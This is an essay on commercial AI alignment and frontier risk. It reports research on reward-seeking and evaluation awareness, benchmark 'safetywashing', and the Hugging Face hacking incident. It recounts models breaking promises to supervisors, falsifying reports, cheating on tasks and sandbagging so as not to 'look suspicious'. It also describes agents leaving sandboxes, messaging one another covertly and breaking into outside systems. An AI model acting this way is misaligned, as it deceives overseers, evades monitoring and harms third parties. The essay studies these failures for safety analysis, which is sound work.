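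Alignment start-ups seem unlikely to displace much charitable funding, because most venture capital would never have gone to charities. They could still draw experienced researchers away from work that nobody will buy. This risk is smaller if they mostly hire software engineers, or if a frontier lab would otherwise have hired the same researchers. Some of their products, such as interpretability tools, could help detect deception in a frontier model, while others, such as content screening, have much less to do with loss of control.

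### Frontier hazards that companies now have reasons to address

The strongest evidence against diversion is that commercial interests have expanded to include some frontier hazards. In 2023 a lab could sell a chatbot without solving any problem specific to very capable systems. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's new model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, a level at which the company's rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI now has to do research on those safeguards to bring the product to market.

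OpenAI is also spending more on monitoring its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the company had paused some frontier training and was adding monitoring that increases computing costs by about a fifth. This doesn't fulfil the 2023 promise, even though the percentages match, because that promise was for research on controlling future systems rather than monitoring current ones. But it is a considerable expense for a company that had refused its superalignment team's requests for chips.

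Commercial demand can also pull outside researchers towards frontier hazards. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessments could take time that the four organisations would have spent on other research, but they also give outsiders a closer look at frontier systems.

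These incentives are stronger for some hazards than for others. A cyberattack has identifiable victims and can lead to lawsuits, so a company has an obvious reason to prevent it. Most of the dangers on Dai's list, such as the effect of extreme power on human character, still have no such consequences for the company. According to the equilibrium argument, commercial incentives for work on existential risk were quite low until recently and have risen since an AI system hacked the company Hugging Face. As these incentives rise, companies will do more of this work themselves, and outside funders will have less reason to pay for it.

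## Whether commercially aligned models look safer than they are

Companies now pay for monitoring and outside assessments of their most capable models. These measures protect people only if someone can tell a safe model from one that merely looks safe. Critics suspect that commercial alignment work makes this harder, because training models for approval may remove only the bad behaviour that people notice.

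### The charge that RLHF covers up problems

The people whose ratings guide RLHF miss many errors. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people who checked a model's summaries overlooked more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In other research, people missed security flaws that AI assistants had introduced into code. Models can also get better ratings by sounding confident when they are wrong. Casper and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation, meaning that fully overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. They are less certain that RLHF causes flattery, which also appears in models that have only been pretrained.

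Critics argue that RLHF hides faults that researchers ought to study, and that it gives companies a false sense of security, so nobody looks for deeper solutions. Christiano answered both points in his 2023 defence of RLHF. He wrote that researchers can still train models without it, or train one with a weak overseer and have a stronger overseer check the results. He also thought RLHF makes the important failures easier to study, because a model that learns from ratings might learn to mislead its raters. He argued that without RLHF, people would try many cruder fixes before anyone saw a realistic case of this.

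He expected companies to use those cruder fixes if they didn't have RLHF, and to adopt RLHF later as it became easier. In his view, the objection depends on unreasonable optimism about how often superficial problems lead people to find deep solutions.

His answer is convincing for researchers inside a lab, who can examine a model before and after each stage of training. It is less convincing for customers and most governments, who see only the finished model, and outsiders need the company's permission to study earlier versions. Cruder fixes might also hide less than RLHF does. If a chatbot blocked a list of offensive phrases, users would soon find some that weren't on the list and get a more accurate idea of the model's faults.

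### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can also make its models look safer through its choice of tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the tests on a common scale and used the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models as each model's capability score. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one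 is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant greater safety.

The table gives some of the results, along with the same calculation for the amount of computing used to train each model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising strong models | 88.8% | 91.6% |
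| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
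| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, MT-Bench is a capability test. It is also one of the tests closest to what customers want from alignment, and some of the best base models (models without chat training) beat many chat models on it.

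A high correlation with capability means that a company could probably raise its score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. The improvement may still be real, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whatever the reason. A safety technique can also improve one model even if capability explains most of the differences between models. For example, the Brier score, which rewards a model for matching its confidence to its chance of being right, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, but researchers can still use it to compare two ways of improving the same model's confidence estimates.

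A low correlation with general capability shows only that a benchmark measures something else, which may or may not be useful. With 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction is hard to distinguish from chance. The strongly negative results are more informative. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and the trend was almost as strong among base models, so RLHF can't be its only cause. A company that improved its score on this sycophancy test would have done so despite the trend.

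Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had reported better results on one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety improvement, against the advice of the test's creators. That part asks questions whose answers are clear from the text, and the creators included it for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent safety tests often run a model as an agent and record whether it lies, cheats or breaks out of its restrictions. These tests are closer to MACHIAVELLI than to TruthfulQA, and larger models don't automatically do better on them. But they are informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test.

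### How grading can teach a model to please its grader

Training can produce the desired behaviour for the wrong reason. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI system for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The system learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. Nobody could have seen this during training, because running to the right always led to the coin.

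A grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning, can be a similar shortcut. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or it could learn to work out what the grader checks and deliver that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so further training can't correct the reward-seeking one. They behave differently when the grader makes a mistake, or when the model has reason to think its answers aren't being graded.

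Some of this behaviour is already common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models that write code to produce the expected answers to particular tests, train on the test data or play down problems in their work, though it calls the pattern still somewhat incoherent. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model could have several motives close to a desire for reward, and that these motives carry different risks.

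### An experiment on OpenAI's o3

To tell whether a model is pleasing its grader, researchers have to change what it believes about the grader and see if its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

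The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, until it acted as if their contents were true. They did this instead of telling the model what the grader wanted because capable models often recognise such a statement as a test. For example, some documents said that OpenAI's grader prefers one way of writing a loop in a program. A model that then switched to that style might be trying to satisfy the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. To separate these explanations, the researchers included other documents saying that users preferred the opposite style. They also trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped.

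In an invented example, if 80% of the first copy's programs used the grader's style and 30% of the second copy's did, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports this comparison for three harmless features of programming style at four stages of training, with the grader set against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority.

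The researchers then tested honesty instead of programming style. In their test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a tool that it needs to finish its task. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
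|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

Before it read any documents, the late version already broke its promise at about the 87% rate in the table. The large change came from the documents that said the grader rewards honesty. An evaluator who tested only the copy that had read those documents would have thought it fairly trustworthy, although its honesty depended on a belief that someone was grading for honesty. Critics worry about this kind of false assurance.

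Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested the method on a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training raised the gap for Kimi K2.5, another open model, only from 2 to 15 points.

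The gap in o3 clearly grew on two of the four main programming evaluations, but results on the other two were mixed. The tested versions also lacked the safety training that o3 received before release, so the results don't show how often the released model deceived anyone.

The study is limited evidence about commercial alignment work, because the o3 versions learned to follow the grader while they were being trained to solve problems, before any alignment training. Alignment training could change the aims of a model that already pays attention to graders, or it could just teach the model that graders reward politeness and honesty too. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against deception carried over to new situations much less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

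### Why more varied training could strengthen the effect

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread during reinforcement learning. Under its rule, a behaviour's gain in each round of training is proportional to how often the model already shows it, multiplied by how far above average the grader scores it. If the grader scores two behaviours equally, one that appears in 10% of answers gains ten times as fast as one that appears in 1%. The rule predicted changes during training more accurately than the starting frequencies did.

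A general habit of working out what the grader wants may start out rare, but it can be rewarded on almost every task. Suppose a lab trains a model on 100 kinds of task, each with a different grading flaw. A trick that exploits one flaw is rewarded on only one kind of task, while the general habit could be rewarded on all of them. If the lab had spent the same amount of training on a single kind of task, the model would have had 100 times as much practice at the narrow trick.

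*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this sort of reasoning into a mathematical framework. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many settings, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it is at the start.

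If the prediction is right, commercial success could make the problem worse without anyone intending it. A company that sells to hospitals, banks and software firms has a reason to train its models on all of their work. Training on varied tasks also usually makes a model more reliable on new ones.

The evidence is still thin. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo's training was presumably much smaller than o3's, and the effect in o3 was also small early in training, so the two results may be compatible. But reward-seeking may instead depend on details specific to OpenAI's training.

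Christiano told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His 2023 essay left open whether the deeper problems with RLHF would come before or after AI had transformed society. The new warning doesn't contradict that, but it suggests that he takes very seriously the possibility that they will come before.

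### Better behaviour and better recognition of tests

Anthropic's latest models show why good test results have become hard to interpret. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

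Mythos 5.2 also showed more evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

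The 3.1% rate that Anthropic measured could mean that it fixed most of the problem, or that the new model breaks rules about as readily as the old one but usually notices when someone may be checking. Suppose a model never misbehaved when it suspected a test, and otherwise misbehaved in 39% of cases, like Mythos 5. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, it would misbehave in 39% of the remaining 4%, or about 1.6% of all cases, which is even lower than 3.1%.

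This calculation combines results from two different sets of tests, so it shows only that the second reading is possible. It also makes an extreme assumption, because a model can consider that a scenario may be a test without being sure of it, and a model that notices a test could still behave just as it would otherwise.

Comparing two models gives some evidence of real improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often. If suspicion were the main reason for the low rates, we would expect Opus 5.5 to leave the sandbox noticeably more often than Mythos 5.2. But this assumes that a model's writing reliably shows what it has recognised, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Højmark and colleagues note that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader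 awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The full paper adds that these signs appeared even where the model never mentioned grading.

There is also direct evidence that awareness can change behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report an episode from Anthropic's system card for an earlier Mythos model. The model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The result would have looked ordinary to an evaluator who saw only the score.

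Comparisons between companies show that behavioural tests still catch a lot. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose measures include how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
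| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these companies sell to customers who prefer agents that don't cheat, yet their models' cheating rates range from less than 1% to more than 60%. Commercial pressure evidently doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model. The two Google models differ by more than 50 percentage points, so a company's reputation is a poor guide to how any one of its models behaves.

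The high cheating rates are easier to interpret than the low ones. A model that cheats in half its runs has a problem, whether or not it suspects a test. OpenAI's result is encouraging but ambiguous. Earlier in 2026, METR recorded a higher cheating rate for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in fewer than one run in 100, a large drop, although the two organisations used different tests. OpenAI may have found a good way to stop its models from cheating, or Astra may be better at recognising when cheating would count against it.

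### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The most direct approach keeps the task the same and changes what the model believes about it. Researchers could train one copy of Mythos 5.2 on documents that describe the sandbox as part of a monitored evaluation, and another on documents that describe it as a customer's ordinary computer system that nobody reviews. If both copies broke out in about 3% of scenarios, the improvement would probably be real. If the second copy broke out in 39%, most of the apparent improvement would have come from recognising tests. A figure in between would mean that real improvement and test recognition had both contributed. Højmark and colleagues suggest using their method in this way for other traits that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure.

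A negative result would need careful interpretation, because the model may not have learned the documents' content or may not recall it during the task. Recall was poor in some of the o3 experiments. Stating in the prompt that a situation is real would take less work but be less reliable. When researchers gave GPT-5.5 a prompt in which users and a grader favored different styles of code, the model treated the contrast as a test and used the style the users favored.

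Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to directly change its awareness that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues report a similar experiment in which Anthropic found a pattern in Claude Fable 5's internal activity that corresponded to the grader. When Anthropic pushed the activity away from that pattern, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The equivalent experiment here would suppress the pattern for "this is a test" and count the breakouts again. But suppressing one pattern can disturb others, so the model might misbehave only because it was confused.

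A simpler check would be to sort existing test results by whether the model voiced suspicion. If breakouts were more common in the cases without suspicion, that would support the second reading. But suspicion isn't random, since a model is more likely to notice a test when the scenario is contrived or the temptation is too obvious. And with suspicion in 96% of cases, a set of 500 scenarios would contain only about 20 without it.

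Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests. If a company monitors its own agents at work and finds that they misuse credentials no more often than they did in testing, that is good evidence of real improvement, though it is better evidence about common faults than about rare ones. An agent that fixes software all day seldom has a chance to seize control of anything, so a clean record is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the chance. Failures in real use, such as the hack of Hugging Face, can reveal more, but only after they have caused damage.

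Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. Researchers can compare versions of a model from different stages of training to see whether it became more honest in general or only when it expected someone to check. This comparison requires the company's cooperation, as the o3 study did.

### Commercial work and the weakness of all current tests

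Most of these weaknesses would exist without commercial alignment work. OpenAI's o3 learned to follow graders in a training run that included no safety training. The UK institute doesn't sell anything, and it still had a model that almost always considered whether it was being tested. A charity that built an equally capable model purely for research would have the same difficulty telling whether the model behaved well or was just good at taking tests.

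Commercial work could add to the problem in narrower ways. A company can choose which results to advertise, as Google DeepMind did with BBQ. If it trains its models until they pass its own safety tests, it may partly be teaching them what those tests look like. Removing everyday faults also takes away the experiences that would have made customers cautious. Ellen's argument about perceived safety applies here, but this part has the least evidence because the experiments measured how models behave and didn't test whether buyers or officials came to trust them too much.

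The companies have also published much of the evidence against overconfidence in their models' safety. OpenAI staff helped write the o3 study, and Anthropic reported its own model's suspicion alongside the 3.1%. People who read these documents carefully would be less confident than satisfied customers, so the harm from false assurance depends partly on which group makes the decisions.

Customers give labs a reason to stop agents from cheating in ways that customers can detect. An agent that fakes a passing test leaves its owner with broken software, and published comparisons like Gray Swan's make it easier to switch to a better agent. A bank has no similar way to find out how its agent would behave if the agent believed nobody was checking. The bank would have to ask the lab or an outside assessor to test this, and so far its everyday work with the agent gives it no reason to ask.

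## Whether visible failures lead companies and governments to slow down

Customers have few ways to find a model's hidden faults, and tests can miss them, so people may learn of a fault only when it causes a public failure. A warning sign is a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that alerts companies, governments or the public to a danger. If warning signs make people more careful, commercial alignment work could remove some of their reasons for caution by preventing such failures.

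### The warning-sign argument

The 2026 forum post that set out the commercial-spending equilibrium also describes one for awareness of risk. Failures make companies, governments and the public more worried, so they put more effort into safety. Failures then become rarer, and worry and effort both fade. If an outside funder pays for work that prevents failures, companies and governments worry less and do less themselves.

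Suppose a lab would have 12 public failures a year with no safety work, each safety team prevents one of them, and the lab funds one team for every failure that still occurs. The lab ends up with six failures and six teams. If a foundation then pays for four more teams, the lab cuts its own from six to four and failures fall to four, so the foundation's four teams reduce failures by only two. If the lab reacted more strongly and funded five teams per failure, it would have only two failures before the foundation's funding, and the foundation's four teams would reduce failures by less than one.

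These numbers are invented, but they show that outside work loses most of its benefit only if the lab reacts strongly to failures. If a lab ignores its failures, preventing one has nearly its full benefit, because the lab would have learned nothing useful from the failure.

Unlike crowding out, this effect applies even to safety work that no company would otherwise have done. Such work might still achieve nothing in the long run, because it makes warning signs less likely. The post makes an exception for work that hardly affects how often failures happen, such as ambitious alignment research or developing ways to verify a treaty.

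The argument also depends on how capable AI is. Until AI systems can take over the world, people can contain a failure and learn from it. The author would welcome more warning signs in this period, even fairly severe ones. For example, governments might agree on a treaty if a group of AI systems copied themselves out of a lab and hacked data centres before people contained them. Once AI can take over, poor safety may lead to a takeover instead of a warning, so preventing failures takes priority.

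In the earlier period, work that prevents warning signs could therefore be slightly harmful as well as useless. The author thinks any harm is small because much of this work would happen anyway. If nobody did it now, small failures would soon prompt companies to do it, and it would then prevent the larger failures too.

When failures are left unprevented, other people bear the damage, and they haven't agreed to suffer it so that an AI company can learn a lesson. An engineer who knowingly left a gap in a system's security would betray both the employer and the victims. The post instead advises funders to pay for other work, which is easier to defend. But nobody can choose how large a failure will be, and the author admits that people may be very unsure whether AI can already take over, so a policy of tolerating failures could easily continue for too long.

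### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents in the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to message one another, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

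Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but many kept hacking because they believed the grader also checked how they had found them. It didn't, so the extra hacking did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

OpenAI had not switched on the safeguards that protect its customers, partly to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during this test. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

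This supports the warning-sign argument in one respect. If those safeguards had been in place, the public would probably never have heard of the incident, and OpenAI would have had less reason to improve its security. But one of OpenAI's main lessons was that it should have been monitoring these tests. A company that adopts a safeguard only after a failure is worse off than one that already had it, unless the failure also teaches it something else.

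The incident also suggests that quiet warnings don't achieve much. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff fixed the problems they found, but the leaders handling the response didn't know how significant the messages were, and testing resumed. The largest changes came only after another company had been harmed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

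### OpenAI's response

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July and said it was imposing strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". It also responded to the incident by shutting down the internal model and restricting researchers' access to it.

The reasons for the next slowdown are less clear. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its upcoming model Astra because of what it might be able to do in a cyberattack. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards before work could continue.

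On 18 August, OpenAI published a wider plan in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. If monitoring raises the most serious kind of alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to stop the activity.

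The plan gave both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Sam Altman had earlier said that the incident forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The incident probably affected the timing and scale of the changes, but some of them would have come without it.

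This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, and it is some of the best evidence for Wei Dai's assumption that leaders hold back a system while they can see something seriously wrong with it. But the pause was short, and work on customers' products continued throughout. OpenAI restarted research as the new safeguards took effect, which is the response Dai worries about.

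OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, didn't follow. It said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet by mid-September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In Gan's model of competing labs, when one lab slows to the pace best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. A warning sign that stops one company for two weeks may therefore do little to slow the industry.

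### Lawmakers and the incident

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and to report serious incidents. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. According to Lieu's office, the bill's thresholds cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI and models that used at least $100 million of computing power. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

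Lieu and Moran cited the incident in their announcement, but it can't have been the reason they wrote the bill. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the published draft is dated 13 July. That was three days before Hugging Face revealed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. In late June, Moran had also introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

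The incident gave the sponsors a stronger case. In August, Lieu argued that Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act that year because models were already hacking other companies. Within days of the disclosure, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the summer's failures "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Warning signs may influence policy most when someone already has a proposal ready. The forum post recommends funding policy advocacy partly for this reason.

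Even a successful kill switch law might not slow AI down. The sponsors' announcement of one such bill, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), quotes a supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicted that developers able to shut down their agents would release products faster and win more customers. If he is right, a failure could lead to a law that makes each system easier to control but also speeds up deployment, much as critics say alignment work does.

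The US government had already intervened more forcefully before the incident became public. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find long-hidden security flaws in widely used software, and the Trump administration began acting as a gatekeeper for new models. By late July it had spent two months restricting frontier releases, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6's full release.

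Officials acted in these cases because of what the models could do, and OpenAI slowed Astra for the same reason. This weakens the warning-sign argument, because testing a model's abilities can make leaders more cautious even if the model hasn't caused harm. Alignment work that prevents failures doesn't remove this source of caution, as long as companies still test their models' full abilities and share the results.

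### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,200 people signed, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

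The letter doesn't mention the Hugging Face incident. Its main concern is that AI systems could soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. In early June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and it explained its support for the letter by citing its earlier research on self-improving AI.

The hack still seems to have influenced some people. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down before the hack, but now thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt until it solved severe alignment problems. One OpenAI employee who signed the open letter said recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had thought.

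But by one count from the day of publication, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed and only 3.3% of OpenAI's. If alarm at the incident had been the main reason for signing, we might expect more support at the company where it happened. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff.

Company leaders were also speaking more openly about slowing down. Altman told reporters in late July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. In September, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slowdown. Anthropic's alignment lead shared it and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". In November, Altman praised Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

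These statements followed both the incident and months of rapid progress, so it's hard to say how much any one failure contributed. Most of them called for companies to slow down together. Amodei still believed a careful company should stay at the frontier, so an alarming failure could strengthen his support for a common rule without persuading him to stop alone.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

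The Trump administration's main response to the summer's failures was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on frontier models:

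- controls inside each company that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Under the text, companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. That wording closely matches the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

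The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but described it as only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and no rules on how fast labs may develop AI. In his model, its audits could lower risk if they lead companies to do more safety work, but they wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain just as much from speeding up. The outcome will probably depend heavily on the auditors. A serious auditor might have noticed the messages OpenAI's agents were exchanging in May, while a weak one could just give investors and customers another reason to trust the company.

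If the checks work well, they will also prevent some public warning signs. That loss seems acceptable if auditors and board members learn about the failures instead and can make companies act on them. Under a voluntary agreement, though, people outside the company may never find out how often this happens.

### Failures that changed little

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the posts and apologised. Less than a week later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

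This failure was among the easiest AI failures for the public to understand, but it didn't stop xAI from winning military work. Officials had presumably been preparing the contract for some time, and they may have seen the posts as a fault that xAI could quickly fix. The case therefore shows that a visible and embarrassing failure does not always make an important customer wait, but not that governments would ignore a model escaping human control.

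The contrast with Hugging Face suggests that the kind of failure matters. Grok's posts offended people, but xAI could delete them and change the chatbot's instructions. OpenAI's agents had got into the company's research systems, so OpenAI had a practical reason to stop some research while it secured those systems. Commercial alignment work that only makes chatbots more polite therefore probably removes few of the warning signs that would lead a lab to pause.

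Even the serious failures of 2026 didn't stop new products for long. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. OpenAI had also made a version of Astra available by then. The failures therefore didn't halt frontier releases for a year, though the companies may have learned from them and added better safeguards in the meantime.

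### Holding back releases while development continues

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November, many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

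Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety or no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

These accounts come mostly from anonymous sources, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the accounts fit the companies' public actions. OpenAI held back Astra and part of its training, and Anthropic later paused the general release of new advanced models. Visible problems can evidently delay a release, and sometimes a training run, without ending development.

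The companies also keep using models that they haven't released. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. A lab can also use such a model in its AI research, so holding back the release gives the public some protection from misuse but may do little to delay the next, more capable model.

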